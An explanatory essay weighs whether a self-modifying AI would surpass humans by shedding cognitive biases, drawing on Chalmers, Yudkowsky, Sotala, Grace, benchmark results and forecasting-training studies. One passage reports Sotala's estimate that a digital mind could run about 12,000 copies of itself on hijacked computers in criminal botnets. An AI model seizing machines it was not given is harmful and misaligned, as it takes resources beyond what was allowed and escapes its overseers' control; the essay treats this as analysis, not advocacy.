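# Would a self-modifying AI surpass human intelligence by shedding human cognitive flaws?

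## The argument and its terms

Some people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to surpass human beings for several reasons. Computer chips run faster than nerve cells, engineers can add hardware to a machine but not to a brain, and anyone can copy a program. Another reason is that human thinking is flawed. People misjudge risks, lose track of long calculations, get bored, and cling to beliefs that flatter them. An artificial mind need not have these flaws, and if it did, it might remove them by rewriting its own code. So a machine that lacked these flaws but was otherwise as capable as a person would be more capable overall.

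That packs several separate claims into one step, and taking them apart requires some definitions.

In this argument, intelligence means the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. A person who can run a farm, learn a language and sit on a jury has far more of it than a program that can only play chess. Human-level AI is an artificial system whose overall performance matches a capable human's, though it may be much better at some tasks and much worse at others. Superhuman intelligence is overall performance above that of the best humans, by any margin.

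A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard, such as logic, probability theory or the reasoner's own goals. For example, someone who thinks flying is more dangerous than driving because plane crashes make the news misjudges the probabilities in a predictable direction. A heuristic is a simple rule that reaches an answer with little information or computation, such as "eat at the restaurant with the longest queue". The two overlap because a simple rule goes wrong in regular ways when the circumstances don't suit it, as when the queue is a coach party. But a heuristic is not a fault in itself, and much of the dispute over the argument is about how many human flaws are really heuristics used in the wrong circumstances.

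Self-modification is when a system changes its own code, design or weights (the numbers a neural network adjusts in training), or builds a changed successor. For example, a program might replace its own search routine with a faster one. Recursive self-improvement is self-modification in which each improvement makes the system better at producing the next. An AI might become a better programmer, then find a change to its code that it would previously have missed.

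### The premises

With the terms in place, the argument looks like this:

1. An artificial mind can match human intelligence.
2. Cognitive flaws lower human performance.
3. The artificial mind lacks those flaws, or can remove them.
4. Nothing else about the mind gets worse in the process.
5. Therefore an artificial mind can exceed human intelligence.

The conclusion does not follow without premise 4, which is easy to leave out because it sounds like a formality. Suppose that an editor removes a mind's overconfidence, and the mind then forecasts better but rarely starts anything difficult. Whether it has become more intelligent depends on which effect is larger. Premise 4 is a little stronger than necessary, since the losses need only be smaller than the gains, but the argument requires some premise of this kind.

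The argument also depends on which humans the machine is supposed to surpass. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. A machine that starts as the equal of a capable person and then sheds its faults would improve, but it could still fall short of the best humans. The premises lead to superhuman intelligence only if the improvement is larger than the gap between the machine's starting point and the most intelligent human.

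Such comparisons assume that some measure assigns an intelligence value to every system. Chalmers adopts this as a simplifying assumption and grants that people might question it. He also stipulates that speed alone doesn't count, so a mind that only thinks faster has not become more intelligent. Much of the usual case for superhuman machines is about speed and would not count under this rule, but a mind that stopped making a certain kind of mistake would be more intelligent with or without it.

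### Minds without the flaws, and minds that remove them

Premise 3 joins two claims that need quite different support.

One version of the argument is that an AI would never have human cognitive flaws. On this view, human biases come from the problems that hunter-gatherers faced, the limits of nerve cells, and the order in which parts of the brain evolved. There is no particular reason to expect a machine with a different history to share them. This version doesn't involve self-modification, so it might be true even of a machine that could not alter its own code.

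The other claim is that the machine starts out flawed and edits the flaws out. *Why will an AGI be rational*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes this claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with abilities as broad as a person's). It argues that such a system may begin with many biases but would soon lose them, because removing them only requires rewriting some code. The claim then depends on whether the machine notices a flaw, wants it gone, can change it, and can tell afterwards that the change was an improvement, regardless of where the flaw came from.

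Which claim an advocate can use depends partly on how he defends premise 1. One of Chalmers' arguments for human-level AI is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. A whole-brain emulation, a program that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think as that person does, is a very clear example of a machine that matches a human. But it would also have all of that person's biases at first, so anyone who rests premise 1 on emulation has to rest premise 3 on editing. A machine designed from scratch on unfamiliar principles could more plausibly be free of human faults from the start, but it is much less obvious that it would match humans in everything else.

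### How strong a conclusion, and how large a gap

The "can" in the conclusion leaves open whether superhuman intelligence by this route is possible, likely or necessary. To show that it is possible, an advocate needs only one conceivable mind for which all four premises hold. To show that it is likely, the advocate needs the premises to hold for the kind of machine that people will actually build, so evidence about real systems becomes relevant. The claim that it is necessary, meaning that any human-level mind able to modify itself must end up above humans, is much easier to refute, because one coherent counterexample is enough. *Why will an AGI be rational* describes such a counterexample, a highly intelligent being whose irrationalities include a strong wish to leave all of them unchanged, and which therefore stays as it is. The paper treats such cases as artificial and rare, and so argues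 only that most self-modifying minds would converge on rationality.

How far an AI would surpass humans is a separate question. Chalmers has a third label, "AI++", for a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Removing flaws seems unlikely to produce such a system by itself. If a mind has a fixed set of flaws, correcting them all brings only a fixed gain. Going from slightly above human intelligence to far above it requires a source of continuing improvement, and the usual candidate is recursive self-improvement.

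He concludes that there will be AI++ within centuries, "absent defeaters". Defeaters are whatever prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, and he names disasters, disinclination and active prevention as potential ones. This claim is stronger than "likely", but it is conditional. The condition matters for self-modification because the systems may be artificial as well as human, so a machine's disinclination to build anything better would count as a defeater.

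### Where the reasoning comes from

The idea that machines might improve machines past the human level is usually traced to the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He reasoned that a machine which far surpassed humans in every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Good thus presents the outcome as inevitable and far beyond human intelligence, but his reasoning does not involve human flaws. He starts from a machine that is already far above humans, whereas the argument from flaws is meant to explain how a machine would get there. Good also thought that the first such machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry and that man would build it "in his own image", which does not obviously support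 the idea that it would lack human faults.

Chalmers calls the step from human-level AI to AI+ the extension premise, and the step from AI+ to AI++ the amplification premise. Shedding human flaws is one possible reason to accept the extension premise, but there are others. Chalmers's own argument, as summarised in LessWrong's *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence*, is that if people reach human-level AI by a method they can easily improve, a somewhat better version of that method will yield a somewhat more intelligent system. Programming appears to be such a method, but biological reproduction is not, because it produces only human-level intelligence. The same page lists seven features that, according to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, would make an artificial mind easy to extend. They include more computing resources, faster communication, easy copying, easy editing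 and, last on the list, improved rationality.

Flaws have a larger role in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The third part of the paper compares human minds with what he calls minds in general. He first explains why we should expect the human design to have defects. Natural selection has no foresight, and it can hardly ever make two changes at once that help together but do harm separately. His example is the genetic code, which uses 64 three-letter "words" to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Selection has never given a spare word to a new amino acid, because the change would wreck almost everything in the organism unless millions of other changes came with it. Deliberate reasoning arrived last, on top of much older systems that had evolved without it.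 By his figures, modern humans have existed for 50,000 to 100,000 years, which is too short a time for those systems to adapt to deliberate reasoning.

He then lists ten advantages that minds in general would probably have over human ones. Only one, "freedom from evolutionary misoptimizations", is squarely about flaws. By misoptimizations he means traits that helped human ancestors reproduce but now get in the way of what people say they want. He writes that if people could edit their own source code, they would enjoy lettuce as they now enjoy chocolate, like the treadmill, and turn boredom down when they did their taxes. These defects of appetite are flaws by the standard of a person's own goals, but none of them is a mistake in logic or probability, which is what most people mean by human irrationality.

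Two more entries concern abilities that humans lack. People cannot observe how they form memories or allocate attention, let alone watch a single neuron, and programmers have no sense that perceives code the way eyes perceive shapes. A catch-all entry for whatever evolution "just didn't think of" covers good designs that no series of small useful steps would have reached. The remaining six entries are additional strengths, including serial speed, room for more hardware, and the ability of AIs to share thoughts and skills. Overall, the list is more about strengths machines could add than human flaws they could leave out.

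A shorter list in the same part offers some evidence for premise 3, but only from existing computer programs. These programs don't get bored, and they can carry out long tasks without the errors that distraction or an overfull short-term memory causes in people. Yudkowsky's example is the optimizing compiler, a program that turns programmers' code into efficient machine instructions. It outperforms people on large amounts of code partly because tedium does not affect it. So the absence of a human weakness can improve performance, at least in a narrow task. But Yudkowsky warns that such advantages "will not necessarily carry over to real AI". A general intelligence would be as many layers removed from the program underneath it as a person is from a cell, and what is true of the lower layer need not be true of the upper one.

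### Seed AI

The self-modifying AI in this argument is what Yudkowsky calls a seed AI, an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. He contrasts weak and strong self-improvement. In the weak kind, the improver stays the same while the material it works on grows. Human brains, for example, have hardly changed while human knowledge has accumulated, and each discovery makes further discoveries easier. In strong self-improvement, the changes also alter the improver itself. An optimizing compiler does neither, because it applies a fixed set of routines and stops when it has used them up.

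Yudkowsky does not present self-improvement as an easy way to create intelligence, because a seed AI needs some intelligence before its efforts are useful. In the early stages, he expects human programmers to do nearly all of the improving. LessWrong defines "seed AI" more strictly, requiring the AI to rewrite its own source code without human intervention. Under either definition, removing a bias would be one improvement among many, and it would contribute to a recursive process only if it made the AI better at finding the next correction.

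Yudkowsky's main reason for thinking that AI would not stop at the human level is that it would be too great a coincidence if every path to further improvement were blocked at exactly the level of the first species able to ask the question. This reason would be just as strong if humans had no biases. It supports the same conclusion as the argument from flaws, but independently, so an objection that refutes that argument may not refute his position.

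### Where the objections bear

Some critics reject premise 1. Chalmers cites J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, who argued for various reasons that computers could never do what human minds do. He replies that an artificial mind need not be a conventional computer. The step from the premises to the conclusion has a subtler problem. If a machine has none of the human flaws and still only matches humans, it must be worse than they are at something else, and the overall comparison already takes its lack of those flaws into account.

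One could object to premise 2 that the flaws do less harm than they appear to, or that they are side effects of shortcuts that a mind with limited time and memory is right to take. A commenter on *Why will an AGI be rational* made a similar objection, that some biases are heuristics, which are useful when information is scarce. The author partly conceded the point, saying he should have written "correct" instead of "remove".

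If the shortcuts are useful, premise 4 is doubtful too. Yudkowsky himself gives the best warning in the first part of his paper, where he discusses attempts to clean up the human design. Evidence from patients with brain damage suggests that the patch of brain that recognises faces is also used to acquire fine visual expertise of any kind. An engineer who left it out of an AI as a peculiarity of social primates would therefore remove a general ability. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* suggests that even the noise and patchwork of the human brain might help with discovery, because distraction leads people to things they had no reason to look for.

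Each version of premise 3 faces its own objection. One version claims that the AI never had human flaws, but critics can point out that a machine that people build, or that learns from people, may inherit human faults or acquire others of its own. The other version claims that the AI edits out its flaws. Critics can reply that a flawed AI may see nothing wrong with itself and so have no reason to change, and that even if it does see the flaw, it has to diagnose, repair and test itself using the same flawed mind.

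The last objection is that a machine might get somewhat above the human level, but improvement would then slow down as each further gain became harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that if AI systems come to automate AI research, the feedback from better AI researchers building better systems could outweigh those diminishing returns.

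## Whether matching humans leaves room above them

Suppose somebody builds a machine whose overall performance equals a capable person's. Whether it could do better by losing its flaws depends on how it got to that level. A toy model shows why. Let

performance = capacity × (1 − share lost to flaws)

where capacity is what a mind would achieve if it never went wrong in a systematic way. Say that a human has a capacity of 100 and loses 20% of it to flaws, and so performs at 80. Nobody has measured either quantity, and the numbers are only an illustration.

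Three hypothetical machines differ in their capacity and flaws. A "corrected copy" has every human faculty and none of the flaws, so it performs at 100. A "faithful copy", such as a whole-brain emulation, has both the faculties and the flaws. It performs at 80 and would reach 100 if it lost all its flaws. A "smaller machine" has an unfamiliar design, a capacity of only 80 and no human flaws. It also performs at 80, but it has no human flaws to remove.

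| Machine | Capacity | Share lost to flaws | Performance now | Performance without flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected copy | 100 | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| Faithful copy | 100 | 20% | 80 | 100 |
| Smaller machine | 80 | 0% | 80 | 80 |

"Human-level" describes the result of the multiplication without specifying either factor, so a tester who sees only the score of 80 cannot tell the faithful copy from the smaller machine. A machine that performs at 80 and loses a share *f* of its capacity to flaws must have a capacity of 80/(1 − *f*). Among human-level machines, those with the worst flaws therefore have the most room to improve by correcting them. Correction gains a machine nothing if *f* is zero, 20 points if *f* is 20%, and 80 points if *f* is a half.

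The smaller machine is a problem for the argument from flaws because it matches humans but has no human flaws to shed, so it has nothing to gain from shedding them. The advocate needs to add that the machine's capacity is at least as large as a human's. An emulation meets that condition by construction, but for any other design someone has to show that it holds.

A score of 100 would not necessarily be superhuman either. An exceptional person with a capacity of 110 who loses only 5% of it performs at 104.5, which is higher than the corrected copy can score.

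The model treats capacity and flaws as separate, but some biases may save computation, in which case removing them would use up capacity. It also puts every ability on one scale, although real machines are much better at some things than at others.

### Whether humans are near the ceiling

Correction can't improve the smaller machine, but its builders could still give it more capacity, unless 80 is close to the most any mind can have.

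Chalmers bases his extension premise, the step from AI to AI+, on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He therefore only has to show that people will create AI by such a method, or by one that soon leads to it. He thinks most candidate methods qualify. Almost every program anyone has written could be better in several respects, and if a learning algorithm or simulated evolution produced an AI, researchers could probably soon improve the algorithm or extend the evolutionary process.

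Brain emulation is an exception because improving the method does not obviously lead to greater intelligence. Once an emulation is accurate enough, a more accurate one is no cleverer. Chalmers still expects emulations to help, because people could run them on faster hardware, modify them, or use them to study how thinking works, but he says that some other path to AI+ would have to supplement them. Because an emulation copies a human brain, it is the one machine that certainly has human flaws to shed, and removing them would have to be part of that other path.

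An opponent could reply that humans are already as intelligent as a system can be, or that they are at a local maximum, with no easy path from minds like theirs to better ones. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible. He writes that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper bound or come close to one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts humans nearer the bottom of the scale. In a remark reproduced on organism.earth, he calls them "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", who filled that niche because they got there first. His reasoning seems to be that a lineage that gradually grows cleverer will start a civilisation as soon as it is clever enough, and so probably long before it is as clever as it could be. This places humans just above the threshold for starting a civilisation, but it doesn't establish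 how much higher intelligence can go.

Some limits on human brains come from the body. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book, attributes the human level of intelligence to accidents such as slow neurons and the need for a skull to fit through a primate's birth canal, and denies that this level is a "natural plateau". AI Impacts (2022), a research group that studies how AI might develop, adds that energy use limited brains more than it would limit machines.

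AI Impacts is also more careful about which tasks leave room for improvement. People can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and nobody could choose lunch from a menu much better than they do, although a machine might choose faster or more cheaply. Many other tasks, such as winning at Go, don't appear to have a limit so close to human performance. The group says it knows of no reason to think brains are near the limits of possible intelligence, but it also says it has not seen a careful accounting across tasks.

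It also points out that a single brain doesn't prove that human-level AI is possible if the term means a machine that can do any task as well as any human, because no individual can do that. Each brain may have room only for the knowledge that one career requires, in which case a machine that could follow every career would need far more storage than a brain. The whole population of human brains does show that such performance is possible. A machine that met this standard would be better overall than any one person, so by the definition used here it would already be superhuman, even if nobody had removed a flaw from it.

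Something can be physically possible without anyone being able to make it. AI Impacts gives the example of the exact arrangement of water in Niagara Falls over the last ten minutes. It is possible, since it just happened, but people may never be able to recreate it on purpose. The group sees no comparable obstacle to building a superhuman mind and concludes that doing so is very likely feasible. Its case rests largely on the absence of known obstacles, plus some hardware advantages, which seems enough to show that a superhuman mind is likely feasible but not that it must be.

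### How wide the human range is

A slightly better method might only turn a machine of average human intelligence into a slightly above-average one, still short of AI+. How much this matters depends on how much intelligence varies among people.

Yudkowsky thinks the average human and the most intelligent are close together. In *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, he describes two diagrams he draws in lectures. The everyday scale of intelligence runs from the village idiot to Einstein. On the scale he thinks relevant to AI, a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left, and the line continues to the right. If he is right, a machine that matched the average human would need only a small improvement to surpass the best, and losing even a few modest flaws might be enough.

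Katja Grace (2015) argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* that the smartest humans may just be better instances of the same design as the slowest, rather than having a better design. She therefore rejects the inference, which people sometimes make, that AI should cross the whole human range almost instantly because the brains of the slowest and sharpest humans are almost identical.

Her analogy is a yard full of rocket cars that look much the same, though some can do a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank, which might take an afternoon to fix because almost all the design work for a fast car is already in it. Getting from the first home-made car to a rocket car might take two centuries. So if you are building your own car, and it is not yet as fast as the slowest rocket car, you can't conclude that it will soon be very fast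 once it reaches two miles an hour. Similarity between human brains is an equally poor guide to how quickly AI will move from one human's level to another's. A dead brain can closely resemble a living one, but AI passed the level of a dead human years ago and did not quickly surpass living humans.

Grace adds that if much of the variation in human intelligence comes from harmful mutations, then the amount of variation depends on how quickly new mutations appear and how strongly selection acts against them. People would differ by about as much whether a better design was easy to find or nearly impossible, so the variation is weak evidence about how hard it is to improve intelligence by design. In the comments below the piece, she says that machines will probably go far beyond humans, but that she doesn't see how the similarity of human brains supports that conclusion.

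The rocket cars also help in thinking about flaws. The argument from flaws treats the human-level machine as a car with a broken tank, in which the hard work is done and a repair will make it go faster. The smaller machine is a working car of a slower design, and only new engineering would make it faster. One reader asked Grace whether computers might quickly become better instances of their own design. She answered that the best AI at any time is by definition the best that people have designed, and that after so much effort it would be strange to have a good design but only broken, easily fixed instances of it.

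Removing a bias from a faithful copy of a human brain differs from repairing a car with a broken tank, because a mechanic can look at other cars to see how a working tank is built. If all humans share the bias, there is no unbiased brain to copy from, so removing the bias may require design work.

### Builders and their own level

Yudkowsky argues that progress is unlikely to stop at exactly the human level, because that would be a coincidence. This assumes that nothing singles that level out, but it is the level of the people building the machines. Designers of any ability might find progress harder as their machines approach their own level, because they run out of good examples to show the machine or can no longer tell a better answer from a slightly worse one. If so, it would be no coincidence for human designers to slow down near the human level.

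Chalmers mentions a strong form of this objection, in which the human ability to create intelligence runs out at the human level. He gives it little credence, partly because people seem able to improve on systems they can emulate. The weaker form, in which progress slows near the human level but doesn't stop, is harder to dismiss. How serious it is probably depends on whether the builders have to judge the machine's work themselves. In chess the rules decide who has won, so a program can train until it beats its programmers. If the only test of an answer is whether a capable person finds it convincing, the builders' ability might well limit the machine. The weaker form suggests only that progress might be different near the human level than before it, and gives no reason to think better minds are impossible.

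### Gains that need no flaw removed

The smaller machine can also improve by gaining capacity. Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveys ways a mind that runs on a computer might outdo people. Many of them would work whether the mind had no flaws or kept all of its flaws.

Speed is the simplest advantage. A mind that runs 10% faster than another gains more than a month of extra thinking in a year. Sotala argues that, with equal skills and resources, it would outcompete the slower mind. Larger ratios look possible in theory. According to a summary of Bostrom's figures quoted by AI Impacts, neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times as fast. Signals travel about a million times faster through optical links than along nerves. These ratios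 don't translate directly into speed of thought, because nobody knows how many processor cycles it takes to do the work of one neuron firing. Under Chalmers's rule, a mind that only runs faster has not become more intelligent, though it would still get more done before a deadline.

Adding processors often brings less speed than one would expect. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which says that if a fraction *f* of a program's work can run in parallel, then *n* processors make it faster by a factor of

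1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

If 90% of a program's work can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it only about ten times faster, because the remaining tenth must still run one step at a time. The spare processors could still serve as something like a larger working memory, letting a mind follow more trains of thought at once or weigh more considerations in a decision. Sotala notes that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species, and takes this to suggest that more parallel power could make a mind generally more intelligent. This would count as a real gain under Chalmers's rule.

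Humans have no equivalent to copying a digital mind, which requires only access to the hardware to run it. A child takes nine months to gestate and then two or even three decades to become productive, and raising one in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, by the estimate Sotala uses. If skills come in separable modules, one digital mind could also learn something once and pass it on to all the others.

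Sotala estimates that one mind could run 12,000 copies of itself on hijacked computers. One study found criminal networks of up to 350,000 infected machines. Folding@home, a volunteer computing project, got about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second from 290,000 machines. If personal computers became a hundred times more powerful, and a mind needed 10^13 operations a second, the largest criminal network could run about 12,000 minds. The estimate depends heavily on how much computing a mind needs. The paper also cites an estimate of 10^14 operations a second for an AI, which would reduce the number of copies to 1,200, and one of at least 10^18 for a real-time brain emulation, which is more than the whole network could provide.

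Many copies of one mind may not make a greater intelligence. Sotala reports an argument by James Bach that corporations and universities are already agents more powerful than any individual, and that AI would only give them more of the same power. Sotala replies that an organisation can gain parallel power by adding people but can't make any of them think faster, and that it becomes less efficient as it grows. Twelve thousand copies of one mind would also share its flaws, so they would tend to make the same mistakes, whereas people with different blind spots can sometimes correct each other.

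Sotala treats these advantages as conditional. Faster thinking and copying need enough hardware. Overcoming biases, sharing skills and making good use of parallel computing power depend, to differing degrees, on the mind being easy to understand and modify. So a machine that nobody understands might become faster and be copied many times while keeping all its flaws.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics shows most clearly whether a machine can outperform most people while it still has faults, and its comparison with humans has changed very quickly. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes a test of grade-school problems that OpenAI set five years ago, on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60% and the company's model scored 55%.

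FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a much harder test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. The top level, Tier 4, now has 43 problems, after a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 and removed 7.

*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when it appeared in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has reached 97.6%. Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own. These results call for some caution because OpenAI funded FrontierMath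 and has exclusive access to part of it.

The score puts Astra far above most people, and probably above most mathematicians outside their own specialities. It doesn't show that Astra can do what no human can, since the people who set the problems knew the answers. Testing that requires problems nobody has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. The systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, on a budget of $300 a problem. Astra solved two and the other four solved none.

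More results followed on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released a large collection from a model that it has not made public. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the collection contains 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, and that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems to attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint about earlier claims, that "successes are announced and failures are not", but for this collection we have at least a rough count of attempts. If each family counts as one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems it was given. Lean has checked many of the proofs, but other experts have not yet reviewed all of the work.

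This is evidence against the idea that builders slow down as their systems approach their own level, at least in mathematics. In five years OpenAI's systems went from slightly below schoolchildren to research problems, with no obvious pause at the level of the people who built them. But Mint points out that answers in mathematics are right or wrong, so a model can learn from its mistakes. That makes mathematics one of the fields where the builders' own judgement matters least. The best model at mathematics also isn't necessarily the best at everything. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 167.

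These systems still make plain errors of fact. The Russian-language site kv.by reports in *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-6.1 Sol* that OpenAI's internal tests found factual error rates of about 4.0% for Astra and 4.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) places GPT-6.1 Sol one point below Astra on its general index, yet reports a "hallucination rate" of 54%, down from 60% for the previous model. Among the questions that the model fails to get right, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

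In the toy model, these machines resemble one that has a capacity of 150, loses 30% of it to flaws, and performs at 105. It passes the human score of 80 without correction because its extra capacity more than offsets its flaws. So removing flaws is not necessary for passing most humans, at least in one field. Such a machine could still gain 45 points from correction, more than the faithful copy could.

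## What human errors cost, and what removing them would gain

In the toy model, flaws reduce human performance by 20%, but that figure is invented, and the argument needs a rough estimate of the real one. Sotala thinks the loss is large. He writes that bad reasoning lowers people's standard of living, shortens their lives, makes them easier to manipulate, and draws them into scams that can crash a national economy. He also makes both claims in premise 3, that an emulation might edit out its biases and that an AI of another design might never have them. He sorts human handicaps into three classes, some of which support the argument better than others.

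### Three classes of handicap

The first class of biases comes from limited computing power or from assumptions that no longer hold. When people face a hard question, they tend to answer an easier one instead, without separating the two. Someone asked how much a company will have grown in five years may consider only how fast it has grown so far. This shortcut often works, but it ignores anything that might stop the growth, such as a market with few customers left to win. People can account for such limits, but only if they stop and think. Sotala suggests that a digital mind could edit the shortcut, or treat its output as a first guess to check.

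The second class concerns how people understand other minds. People have to infer each other's beliefs and motives from slight cues. Sotala argues that evolution probably gave humans a great deal of specialised machinery for this, because their success depended so heavily on cooperating with others and not being exploited. This machinery evolved only for dealing with humans, so people treat every mind as a human one. For example, they reason about God or an AI as if it were a person, even when an experimenter tells them not to. This handicap mostly matters when people deal with machines, which may also have trouble understanding people. Sotala points out that an AI may begin without a good model of humans, and an emulation that has modified itself may no longer understand people who haven't.

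The third class is beliefs people hold because they are socially useful. Someone who sincerely expects to succeed will find it easier to recruit allies, so evolution may have favoured people who overrate their chances. A more serious possibility is that reasoning mostly finds respectable justifications for what a person already feels. Sotala writes that if human reasoning is biased strongly enough in this way, a mind without the bias could be "immensely more effective" at reaching correct theories. This is the largest gain he claims for any of the three classes, but it depends on the bias being that strong. Losing socially useful beliefs may also have a drawback, because a mind that stopped overrating its chances would have to recruit allies some other way, perhaps by bluffing.

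Sotala describes the kinds of harm that biases do but doesn't estimate how much better a mind would perform without them. John Danaher's review of the paper, on the website of IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), asks whether AIs would have a decisive advantage over humans. He finds that better hardware, self-improvement and cooperation make a "reasonably powerful case" but are "not quite enough in themselves", because someone still has to show that they are the right kind of advantage to produce, say, an intelligence explosion. He mentions the avoidance of human biases as a further advantage but sets it aside. It seems fair to ask for the same evidence there, since a mind that ignores sunk costs will be a better investor but may be no better at designing minds.

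### One error in numbers

Suppose 1% of people have a disease. A test comes back positive for 90% of those who have it and, wrongly, for 9% of those who don't. If a woman from this population tests positive, how likely is she to have the disease?

The tempting answer is 90%, but the correct one is about 9%. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 9% also test positive, which is 891. So there are 981 positive results, and only 90 of them belong to people who are ill. In the usual notation,

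P(ill | positive) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.092

Someone who says 90% has answered the easier question of how often the test detects the disease in people who have it. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect because it ignores how common the disease is.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, shows how serious the mistake is. It adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Over many positive tests, a doctor who always says 9% will average about 0.17. One who admits complete ignorance by always saying 50% will score 0.50, and one who neglects the base rate by always saying 90% will do much worse, averaging about 1.47.

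But if half of the people tested had the disease, the correct answer would be 91%, and a doctor who said 90% would be off by only one percentage point. The same bias can be ruinous or harmless depending on the cases it is applied to, so we can't treat it as a fixed deduction from a person's intelligence.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) describe a case with much higher stakes in *Developing expert political judgment*. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies judged it highly probable that the country had programmes for weapons of mass destruction. About 13% of the world's countries had such weapons, and about 17% of those in the Middle East. Chang and colleagues found no record that the analysts had considered base rates like these. A commission later concluded that Iraq had no such weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons before, so a careful analyst starting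 from the base rate might reasonably have gone well above 17%, but near-certainty would have required very strong evidence.

### How much correction has gained

Perhaps the most drastic way to correct a human judge is to replace him with a formula. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues combined studies that compared two ways of predicting human health and behaviour: clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts of a case in his head, and mechanical prediction, in which a statistical rule does so. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average, but they were substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

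It's hard to say how much of that 10% comes from bias, because a formula also gives the same answer every time it gets the same facts, which a tired clinician may not. But the formula replaces only one stage of the work, since people still have to decide which facts matter and collect them.

Chang and colleagues tested correction more directly, by teaching people to make better forecasts. The experiment ran within four forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Each year, volunteers gave probabilities for some of 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to a control group or to less than an hour of training on common biases, base rates, averaging several estimates and updating on new evidence. They measured forecast accuracy with Brier scores,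 where lower is better.

| Tournament | Forecasters | Untrained score | Trained score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 384 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10–11% |
| 2012–13 | 399 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 213 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 233 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

This is impressive for such a short course, and Chang and colleagues think more intensive training would achieve more. But the gain is modest compared with the differences between people. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, it is between 0.3 and 0.6 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely forecasters' scores vary around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, training would lift an average forecaster above roughly 61% to 73% of untrained ones. That is still far below the best forecasters, and the argument from flaws works only if removing flaws would take an AI past the best humans.

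It is also unclear whether the training worked by removing biases. In the final year, trained forecasters marked which principles they had used, and those who cited comparison classes (groups of similar past cases, which supply the base rate) were the most accurate. This suggests that much of the gain came from correcting base-rate neglect. But in the first year, some volunteers had instead learned to challenge their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, and they improved just as much. Trained forecasters also revised their forecasts more often, which explained part of the gain in at least two of the tournaments, so some of the improvement may have come from more work rather than less bias.

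The volunteers belonged to the Good Judgment Project, the team that won the competition. In *Forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) credit the team's success to the training, incentives for rigorous thinking in teams and prediction markets, grouping the best forecasters into elite teams, and better ways to combine everyone's forecasts. Only the training is mainly about removing flaws from individual minds.

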